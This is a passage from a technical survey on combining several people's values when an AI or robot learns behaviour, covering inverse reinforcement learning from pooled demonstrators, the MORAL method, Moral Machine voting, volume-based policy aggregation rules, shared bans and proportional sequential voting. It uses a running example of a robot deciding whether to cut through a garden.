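The main experiments used two 10-by-10 grid worlds, with 50 demonstrators giving 30 steps each. In one world, the agent fetches milk and should pass crying babies, whom it soothes, and avoid other babies, whom it disturbs. In the other, a boat sails through squares with ten different features. At every noise level, the policy learned from the pooled demonstrations had almost the same return as the mixture. When $\sigma$ rose from 0.5 to 1, the learned policy's return fell from 3.93 to 0.39 in the milk world and from 14.27 to 9.84 in the sailing world.

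The true weight on soothing a crying baby was 0.5, so with $\sigma = 1$, about 31% of the demonstrators would have counted it as bad. "Noise" is an odd word for that difference, because if a third of real people held such a view, most observers would call it a disagreement.

The theorem doesn't cover real moral disagreement because its guarantee is defined relative to $w^\star$, and people who disagree may have no underlying weights in common. If we define $w^\star$ as the average of everyone's weights and treat individual differences as noise, the guarantee applies only to that average, which depends on how many people of each kind are in the sample. In the example of the strict walker and the neighbour, a policy that matches the pooled features crosses the garden on a third of trips. The strict walker considers this wrong, and the neighbour considers it pointlessly slow.

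The assumption of independent noise is also doubtful. People with the same religion or upbringing often differ from others in the same direction, and collecting more data from them doesn't cancel out the shared difference. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that learning from people whose values are "not centered around a reasonable moral system" may lead to undesirable behaviour.

### Asking someone how to weigh the rewards

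*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) keeps the demonstrators' rewards separate and learns how to weigh them from a person's preferences. It first runs IRL on each demonstrator's trajectories, which gives a list of rewards $r = (r_1, \dots, r_k)$. The designer can add a task reward to the list. The agent then trains on a weighted sum of these rewards and regularly asks a person which of two trajectories is better. The method predicts the answers with the Bradley–Terry formula, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do for graded comparisons, using the weighted sum $w\cdot r(\tau)$ as the score of trajectory $\tau$. It keeps a probability distribution over the weights $w$, updates it after each answer, and continues training with the average weights. For the next question, it looks for a pair of recent trajectories where either answer would rule out a large share of the remaining weights.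 By contrast, the designer in the Pac-Man study had to set the relative weights of the rewards by hand.

Peschl and colleagues prove that, for fixed weights that add up to 1, the best policy minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\tau)\,\|\,P_i(\tau)\big)$$

where $P_i$ is the maximum entropy model of demonstrator $i$. This has quite different consequences from pooling. The strict walker's model gives the garden route a probability of 0, so the divergence is infinite for any policy that ever crosses. An absolute ban with any positive weight is therefore a veto, whereas pooling turns it into crossing on a third of trips. In practice, IRL learns a finite penalty. If that penalty is 10 and the two people have equal weight, the robot crosses on 1.3% of trips.

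The method also puts the learned rewards on a similar scale, because otherwise one answer could rule out too many weights. It divides each reward by the size of the return that an imitation of that demonstrator earns. This scale is partly arbitrary, because when all runs have the same length, adding a constant to every step's reward changes the divisor without changing anyone's behaviour. The questions can correct for this, since the person answering compares trajectories and doesn't need to know how the rewards are scaled.

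In the first test, Emergency, an agent had 75 steps to rescue six people and spend as much time as possible at a fire extinguisher. It learned about rescuing from 50 simulated demonstrations and had a task reward for the extinguisher. The simulated respondent always preferred the trajectory that saved more people and used time at the extinguisher to break ties. After 25 questions, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 steps at the extinguisher. Another method had more to learn, because it learned a single reward from comparisons alone, without the demonstrations or direct use of the task reward. After 1,000 questions, it saved 5.62 people and spent 12 steps at the extinguisher.

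Emergency had only one demonstrator, so it tested the questions but not the combination of different people's norms. The second test, Delivery, had two demonstrators. One helped people, the other cleaned dirty tiles, and both avoided breaking vases. The agent also had a reward for delivering packages, and in each run the respondent wanted a particular ratio of deliveries, help and cleaning. With 25 questions per run, most of the learned policies came close to the requested ratio.

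The agent broke more vases when the respondent gave deliveries a high priority, because broken vases did not affect the delivery reward. When Peschl and colleagues removed that reward and had the respondent always prefer trajectories with more broken vases, the agent still learned to break fewer. Both demonstrators avoided vases and neither of their rewards could have a negative weight, so no combination of the two favoured breaking vases. The method has an advantage over averaging because it preserves a norm that all the demonstrators share, whatever the respondent wants, but it preserves a shared prejudice just as reliably.

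The answers in these tests were mostly consistent, unlike those real people will give. When 10% of answers were random, the policies were noticeably further from the requested ratios. Conflicting answers from several people would cause a similar problem, because the method again assumes that people are like-minded and would treat their answers as noisy answers from one person with a single set of weights. Peschl and colleagues therefore have a single expert answer the questions, so the demonstrators provide the options and one person chooses among them.

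### Whose views count

Who that person should be is a question of standing, Baum's term for whose views the system includes. The designer also has to decide how to measure those views and how to combine them. Baum argues that designers must settle all three questions in advance rather than leave them to the AI system, because any procedure for answering them already needs a list of participants. For example, women in several countries first gained the vote through elections in which only men could vote.

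Baum's main example is a self-driving car that learns from its occupants. If they like to drive fast, the car learns to drive fast, and the people who breathe its exhaust have no say. A study Baum cites found that energy use per mile varied by 13% depending on how designers programmed such a car. Likewise, if only walkers provide demonstrations, none of the methods above takes the garden owner's view into account. Adding the owner's own walks would make matters worse, because the owner crosses the garden every day and an algorithm could count this as evidence that crossing is fine.

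Differences in how much data people provide can also unintentionally give them unequal standing. If an algorithm pools all recorded walks, someone who walks a hundred times has a hundred times as much influence as someone who walks once. Noothigattu and colleagues avoid this by using one trajectory per person, but people who provide no data still have no influence. Abia and colleagues describe a similar gap in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on public spending. In Paris, 137,622 people took part in 2023, about 6.5% of the population. Abia and colleagues propose correcting the result with a value system that represents the whole population.

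How to measure views is just as contentious. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her behaviour will speed, while a car that asks her how people should drive will save energy, and either one arguably follows her real views. All the methods that learn from demonstrations in effect measure views by behaviour. MORAL uses both sources, but it learns the rewards from behaviour and only the weights from answers, so it can't represent a norm that people endorse but never follow.

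Baum concludes that society has no single aggregate view, so designers who try to follow society's ethics instead of imposing their own must still make ethical choices. The examples in this section support that conclusion, since changing $p$, the scale or the voting threshold reversed a result even though nobody's views changed. But choosing a procedure can still be less partisan than choosing an outcome. People who disagree about the garden may agree on a fair way to decide about it, especially if they choose the method before they know which side it favours. This requires them to understand the method, and few people could judge the effect of an exponent in a distance formula or a regularisation setting.

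## Choosing a group policy by voting

A group can vote on what the robot should do instead of merging its members' constraints, weights or rewards. People can't vote on every trip, so the usual proposal is to learn a model of each person's preferences and use it to cast that person's vote.

### Voting on single dilemmas

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system for emergencies involving driverless cars. It has four steps:

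1. People compare pairs of outcomes and say which they prefer.
2. An algorithm fits a model of each person's preferences to the answers.
3. It combines the individual models into one summary, because a car with a split second to decide can't consult a million models.
4. In an emergency, the car uses the summary to predict how people would rank the available options, and applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings.

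The answers came from Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a car with failed brakes should spare. In total, 1,303,778 people made 18,254,285 comparisons, or about 14 each. The system describes an outcome $x$ by 23 features, such as how many children it harms and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Each person has a list of weights $\beta$ on these features, and the probability that they prefer outcome $x$ to outcome $z$ is

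$$P(x \succ z) = \Phi\big(\beta \cdot (x - z)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The summary is a model of the same form that uses the average of everyone's weights.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule then hardly matters. Any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never makes an option lose by gaining support will rank the option with the highest score under the average weights first or joint first. Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, extend this result to weaker conditions and consider it useful for a designer who has to justify a decision. But it also means that the averaging in step three settles the result before the vote in step four.

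On 3,000 test dilemmas, the summary chose the same option as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Little is therefore lost in step three, but these figures don't measure whether the individual models are right. In a simulation with ten features and 30 comparisons per voter, the method found the correct winner 84.3% of the time. The real voters each made half as many comparisons, and their dilemmas had more than twice as many features.

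Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine how averaging people's weights affects a minority. Their model has two groups, everyone in a group has the same weights, and the dilemmas are random. The minority wins less than its share of the disputed cases, and the shortfall grows as the two groups' weights diverge. A minority of 30% wins about 26% of disputes if the groups' weight vectors are at right angles, but only about 13% if they are 150 degrees apart. Misreporting makes this worse, because the majority can pull the average in any direction. In any stable outcome where neither group randomises its report, the majority wins every dispute.

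### Turning policies into points

A car in an emergency has a handful of options, but a robot choosing a policy has far more. A deterministic policy picks one action in each state, so there are $|A|^{|S|}$ such policies. With 6 actions and 243 states, that is about $10^{189}$, too many for any voting rule to go through, and policies that sometimes choose at random add infinitely many more.

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, avoid the list by representing each policy by its occupancy measure $\rho$, scaled so that its entries add up to 1. The possible occupancy measures are exactly those that satisfy

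$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)P_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a') \;\text{ for every } s, \qquad \rho(s,a) \ge 0$$

The left side is how often the policy is in state $s$. The right side is how often it starts there plus how often it arrives from another state. Because these conditions are linear, the points that satisfy them form a polytope $\mathcal{O}$, a flat-sided shape like a polygon but usually with many more dimensions. Every point corresponds to a policy, found by dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$.

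A policy's rank for person $i$ is the share of the polytope's volume that the person likes no better:

$$F_i(\pi) = \frac{\operatorname{vol}\{\rho' \in \mathcal{O} : \rho' \cdot R_i \le \rho^\pi \cdot R_i\}}{\operatorname{vol}(\mathcal{O})}$$

A rank of 0.9 means there is a 90% chance that the person likes $\pi$ at least as much as a randomly chosen point of the polytope. The best possible rank is 1.

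These ranks don't depend on the units of the rewards, so they avoid the main difficulty with adding rewards up. If $R_i$ becomes $aR_i + b$, with $a$ positive, every policy's return changes from $J$ to $aJ + b$, because the entries of every $\rho$ add up to 1. The policies that were worse than $\pi$ are still worse, so they fill the same part of the polytope. Potential shaping doesn't change the ranks either, since it adds the same amount to every policy's return.

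The simplest example has one state and two actions, taking the garden route and taking the pavement. The polytope is a line segment. The robot always takes the pavement at one end and always takes the garden route at the other, and a policy that crosses the garden on a share $p$ of trips lies a distance $p$ from the pavement end. The neighbour, who wants the fastest route, prefers this policy to all those that cross the garden less often, so its rank for the neighbour is $p$. Its rank for the strict walker is $1-p$. Doubling the neighbour's rewards or raising the strict walker's penalty from 10 to 100 changes neither rank.

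But the ranks also stay the same if the strict walker's penalty falls to 1.5, barely enough to outweigh the minute saved. With only two options, a mild dislike counts as much as a firm principle. Whether this is a fault depends on how much one trusts the inferred strengths. There is a good case for ignoring them, because one can't tell from behaviour whether someone cares more or chooses more carefully.

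### Four rules for choosing a policy

Alamdari and colleagues adapt two notions of fairness and two voting rules to these ranks.

The first is the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981 for ordinary elections. The idea is that any $x$% of the people can veto $x$% of the options. A group $S$ out of $n$ people blocks a policy if all its members prefer every policy in some region $\mathcal{O}'$ of the polytope, where

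$$\frac{\operatorname{vol}(\mathcal{O}')}{\operatorname{vol}(\mathcal{O})} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{|S|}{n} + \epsilon$$

and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. For example, a group of 60% can block a policy if there is slightly more than 40% of the polytope that they all like better. The core contains the policies that no group can block. It is never empty, and there is a simple way to find a policy in it. Each person in turn cuts off the part of the remaining polytope that they like least, up to about $1/n$ of the original volume, and the algorithm picks a policy from what is left. Finding each cut takes a binary search with repeated volume estimates, so the total running time is polynomial.

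The 2026 paper *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* applies the veto core to statements that a divided group might endorse. It favours the veto core because it gives explicit guarantees to like-minded groups of every size. But the guarantee is weak for one person among many. Someone in a group of 21 can be sure only of avoiding roughly the 5% of policies they like least.

The other three rules each maximise a different function of the ranks:

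$$\text{Quantile: } \min_i F_i(\pi) \qquad \text{Approval: } \big|\{i : F_i(\pi) \ge \alpha\}\big| \qquad \text{Borda: } \sum_i F_i(\pi)$$

Quantile fairness is based on the lowest rank anyone gives a policy. Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that everyone ranks at $1/e$ (about 0.37) or higher, regardless of how many people there are or what they want. The proof uses the centroid, the average of all the points in the polytope. Branko Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex shape leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side. Because rewards are linear in $\rho$, such a cut separates the policies a person likes more than the centroid from those they like less.

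The centroid policy does not depend on anyone's preferences, so there is often a much better one. To find it, the algorithm searches for the highest rank it can give everyone at once. At each step, it calculates the return each person needs for the rank being tested and solves a linear program to check whether any policy provides all of these returns. The search also takes polynomial time, apart from the approximation in the volumes.

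In the worst case, the guarantee can't be improved. Suppose three people each object to only one of three routes, a different one for each person. The best the robot can do is take each route a third of the time, which has a rank of 4/9 for everybody. As the numbers of people and routes grow together, this rank falls towards $1/e$. In the example that Alamdari and colleagues give, each person *likes* only one action, but the rank for three people is then 5/9, so their proof seems to need each person to object to only one action instead.

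Under approval voting, a person approves of a policy if its rank for them reaches a threshold $\alpha$, and the policy with the most approvals wins. A winner always exists, and if $\alpha$ is at most $1/e$, some policy gets everyone's approval. Finding a winner is NP-hard when $\alpha$ is above 7/8. When $\alpha$ is exactly 1, people approve only of their ideal policy, and it is hard even to get close to the largest number of approvals. To see why, suppose each state has two people who want different actions there, so that no policy is ideal for both. The winning policy is then ideal for the largest group in which no two people conflict, and finding such a group is known to be very hard. In practice, mixed-integer programming solvers can handle the problem, since the program needs only one binary variable per person.

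The Borda count normally gives an option one point for each option that a voter ranks below it. Here it uses the volume of policies that each voter ranks below a given policy, so the winner is the policy with the highest total rank. Again a winner always exists, but nobody knows how hard it is to find. Alamdari and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard in general, because ranks rise along an S-shaped curve as returns increase, and sums of such curves are difficult to maximise. If the winner lies on the upper part of everyone's curve, standard convex optimisation finds a good approximation. They also prove that a policy with a rank of at least $q$ for everyone achieves at least a fraction $q$ of the highest possible Borda score, so the quantile rule always achieves at least 37% of that score.

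Borda can reject an option that would beat every other option in a head-to-head vote, a known drawback that *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses. The paper also argues that the usual methods of training language models on human preferences behave much like Borda when people differ, although their designers rarely chose a voting rule deliberately.

The table shows how often the robot crosses the garden under each of the four rules when applied to the line segment, first for the strict walker and one neighbour, and then for the strict walker and 20 neighbours.

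| Rule | One neighbour | 20 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional veto core | 50% | about 95% |
| Quantile fairness | 50% | 50% |
| Approval, threshold 0.9 | up to 10% or at least 90% (tied) | at least 90% |
| Borda count | any share (all tied) | 100% |

The veto core divides the trips in proportion to the number of people on each side. Quantile fairness gives the strict walker as much influence as all 20 neighbours together, and Borda gives the walker none. When a rule accepts several policies, Alamdari and colleagues choose the one with the highest total return. No other policy is then better for some people and worse for nobody, but the choice again depends partly on how the returns are scaled.

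### The warehouse experiments

Alamdari and colleagues compared the rules on a simulated inspection problem with 243 states and 6 actions. An inspector can check one of five warehouses at a time. At each step, an unchecked warehouse has a 50% to 80% chance of going from normal to risky, or from risky to an incident. Each simulated person cares about certain warehouses and receives a penalty for incidents there. The researchers multiplied each person's penalties by a random factor so that the units would differ between people.

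They rescaled the returns so that each person's best possible result was 1 and their worst was 0, then averaged over ten random versions of the problem. The Gini index measures inequality and is 0 when everyone does equally well. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns, so it is close to 0 if even one person gets almost nothing.

| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash, 10 people |
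|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Best for the worst-off | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, threshold 0.8 | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval, threshold 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

In the test with five people, each cared about a different warehouse. Maximising total reward almost ignored one of them. The rule that protects the worst-off also did badly, because it used unscaled rewards to identify who was worst off. Quantile fairness had the most equal results in both tests, followed by Borda. With ten people, Borda and approval voting had slightly higher Nash welfare, though the difference is within about two standard errors.

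The experiment's design favours the rules based on ranks. The researchers gave people arbitrary units, ran the two welfare rules on those units, and then judged every rule by rescaled returns. It is a mistake for a rule to ignore the size of someone's penalties if they are large because that person has more to lose. If the units really are arbitrary, the rank-based rules should be compared with a rule that uses the total of the *rescaled* returns, which the table doesn't include.

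Nash welfare can also serve as the rule itself. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) uses it to combine several people's preferences about a text into one random policy for writing it, by maximising the sum of the logarithms of their expected utilities. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten doesn't change which policy is chosen, because it adds the same constant to every policy's score, but adding a constant to someone's utilities can, so someone has to decide what counts as zero. If a crossing is worth 1 to each of the 20 neighbours and 0 to the strict walker, and a trip by the pavement is worth 0 to each neighbour and 1 to the walker, the robot crosses on 20 trips out of 21, as it does under the veto core.

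*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) covers a family of such welfare functions and distinguishes two ways of applying them. One scores people's average returns over many runs, and the other scores each run and then takes the average. The volume method uses average returns, so it treats crossing the garden on half of all trips as a compromise, even though either the neighbour or the strict walker gets nothing on any single trip.

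The experiments were small. Each rule took less than ten minutes to run, but sampling 500,000 random policies to estimate the ranks took up to two hours for each version of the problem, with 20 processes running in parallel. Alamdari and colleagues say that problems with more than thousands of people, states or actions will need better algorithms.

They also expect that people could sometimes gain by misrepresenting their preferences, as they can under almost any voting rule. But when an algorithm infers preferences from behaviour, a neighbour who wants more influence has to change how they behave, for example by walking unusual routes, until the algorithm infers the false preferences they intend. This protects against misrepresentation when the algorithm learns from records of ordinary life, but less so when it learns from demonstrations that people give on purpose to teach the robot, although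 those are better evidence of their principles.

### An absolute ban as one ranking among others

Alamdari and colleagues assume that each person's reward has already been recovered accurately. Their use of ranks removes errors of scale and shaping, but no others. If an algorithm attributes behaviour caused by hay fever to an ethical principle, that error carries full weight in the vote.

Turning a real principle into a ranking also weakens it considerably. Suppose all three routes are open, and the strict walker cares above all about how rarely the robot crosses the garden. A policy that crosses on one trip in ten has a rank of 0.81 for this person, because 81% of the polytope consists of policies that cross more often. It would pass an approval threshold of 0.8, even though the strict walker may well consider it as unacceptable as crossing every day.

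Policies that never cross have no volume, which is the underlying problem. With three routes the polytope is a triangle, and these policies form one of its edges. Some methods discard such edges for convenience. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025), which is about allocating resources, not ethics, trims the polytope so that every remaining policy takes every action with at least a small probability. Trimming reduces the payoff negligibly, but it would also remove every policy that keeps a ban.

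The volumes also depend on how the designer defines the MDP. Suppose the designer in the two-route example lists two ways through the garden, to the left and right of the roses, which everyone considers equivalent. The segment becomes a triangle, and a policy that crosses on a share $p$ of trips has a rank of $p^2$ for the neighbour and $1-p^2$ for the strict walker. Quantile fairness then has the robot cross on 71% of trips instead of 50%. If the designer instead lists the two sides of the street as separate routes, the robot crosses on 29% of trips. These shifts happen without any change in people's preferences, and a designer could easily cause one without noticing.

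Some voting methods avoid this. One is the maximal lottery, a random mixture of options that no other option beats on average in pairwise votes. According to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), adding copies of one option leaves the probabilities of unrelated options unchanged. A maximal lottery also works when majority preferences form a cycle. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) allows such cycles in the decision process itself by replacing rewards with pairwise preferences. But if one option beats all the others, the lottery always picks it, so the 20 neighbours would get their way on every trip.

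Measuring volume in a different space does not avoid the problem either. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that a uniform distribution over rewards gives some policies more probability than others.

On a realistic map, most random policies never reach the shop. Any competent route would then have a rank close to 1 for everybody, and disagreement about the garden would change the ranks by only a fraction of a percent. Alamdari and colleagues estimated the ranks by fitting an S-shaped curve to their random samples. Near rank 1, the estimates probably depend more on the shape of that curve than on the samples.

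### Imposing shared bans before the vote

A more promising design applies the bans first and then votes on the remaining options. The 2017 driving system already works in this order. It uses the vote only if there is no technical way to avoid the accident and the law doesn't settle what to do. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest adding further ethical principles over time and voting only on cases the principles don't settle.

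Constraints are easy to add to the polytope, because a ban on an action sets its entry in $\rho$ to zero and a limit on expected violations is a linear inequality. The permitted policies form a smaller polytope, possibly with fewer dimensions, and all four rules work on it as before. Grünbaum's result applies to any convex shape, so there is still a policy that everyone ranks above at least 37% of the permitted ones.

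Even a ban that everyone shares needs to be imposed before the vote, because the votes are cast by models of the people, and these models may contain only finite penalties. Suppose three people all refuse to enter the garden, and the algorithm has learned a penalty of 3 for each. During the roadworks in the earlier example, every model prefers the garden, so without the ban the models would vote unanimously for something that all three people consider wrong.

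The new ranks don't reflect how much a ban inconveniences each person. For the neighbour, always taking the pavement has a rank of 0.5 among all policies on the three routes. After a ban on the garden, its rank rises to 1 because it is the neighbour's favourite of the remaining policies. If the group imposes several bans that mainly inconvenience the neighbour, the vote can't make up for it. The designer could keep the original ranks and restrict the vote to permitted policies, but then the 37% guarantee would no longer hold.

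The group also can't use the vote to decide which bans to impose, because the bans must be chosen before the vote. Bans that everyone shares are easy to choose. For the others, the group needs either a threshold, which has the difficulties described in the previous section, or an outside standard such as the law. The law has the advantage of protecting the garden's owner, who has no vote.

Sometimes no policy satisfies everyone's bans, as with the three people in the previous section who between them forbid every route. A linear program can detect this before the robot sets out. The obvious default is to stay at home, unless the errand is urgent, such as fetching medicine. Another option is to drop the bans with the fewest supporters, but that doesn't help here because every route has two objectors. The designer can also turn each person's bans into a limit on violations, and relax all the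 limits equally until some policy meets them. The robot then takes each route a third of the time, which quantile fairness also recommends. This violates each person's bans equally often, but on every trip the robot does something that two of the three people think is wrong.

### Sharing out decisions over time

When a group can't satisfy everyone on every decision, it can still control how often each person loses. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) studies groups that face a series of decisions, with members saying which options they approve each time. Choosing the most popular option every time can give 51% of the members everything they want. The paper's basic requirement is that if a certain percentage of the members always agree, at least that percentage of the decisions should go their way. A stronger version also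 covers members who agree only some of the time.

Three rules meet versions of this requirement:

- **Sequential Phragmén** treats each decision as a load of 1, which its supporters share. It picks the option that keeps the highest resulting load as low as possible, so people who have won less often have an advantage.
- The **Method of Equal Shares** gives everyone the same budget. Supporters of the chosen option split its price, and people who have won often run out of money.
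- **Proportional Approval Voting** gives each person a score of $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$, with one term for each decision they approve, and maximises the total. A person's first win therefore counts for more than their tenth.

If the strict walker and four neighbours share a robot for ten trips, all three rules send it through the garden eight times and along the pavement twice. The rules differ in how much information they need in advance. Sequential Phragmén needs none, but it may leave every member of a like-minded group with less than the group's share. Equal Shares needs the number of trips. Proportional Approval Voting has the strongest guarantees, but it needs everyone's preferences about every trip, and computing its exact result is NP-hard. A faster approximate version keeps the same guarantees.

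Chandak and colleagues returned to the Moral Machine data to compare these rules with a single averaged view. They trained a separate model for each of 197 countries and one combined model on an equal number of answers per country. They tested the models on 100 dilemmas, each with 100 options, chosen to produce strong disagreement. The combined model made the same choice as a simple popularity vote in 84% of cases. Proportional rules distributed satisfaction much more equally and left countries in the bottom quarter better off. A single model trained on everybody's answers therefore mostly follows the largest bloc instead of blending their views, which supports the criticism of averaging that Feffer and colleagues made on theoretical grounds.

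These rules treat each decision as separate, but in an MDP each action changes later options. They also ignore how much a decision matters to someone, unless the designer adds weights. Proportionality works well when people can accept losing some of the time, such as when they disagree about whether the robot should take the quick or the scenic route. But the strict walker would still object to all eight crossings, and the robot would still be among the garden owner's roses on four days out of five.
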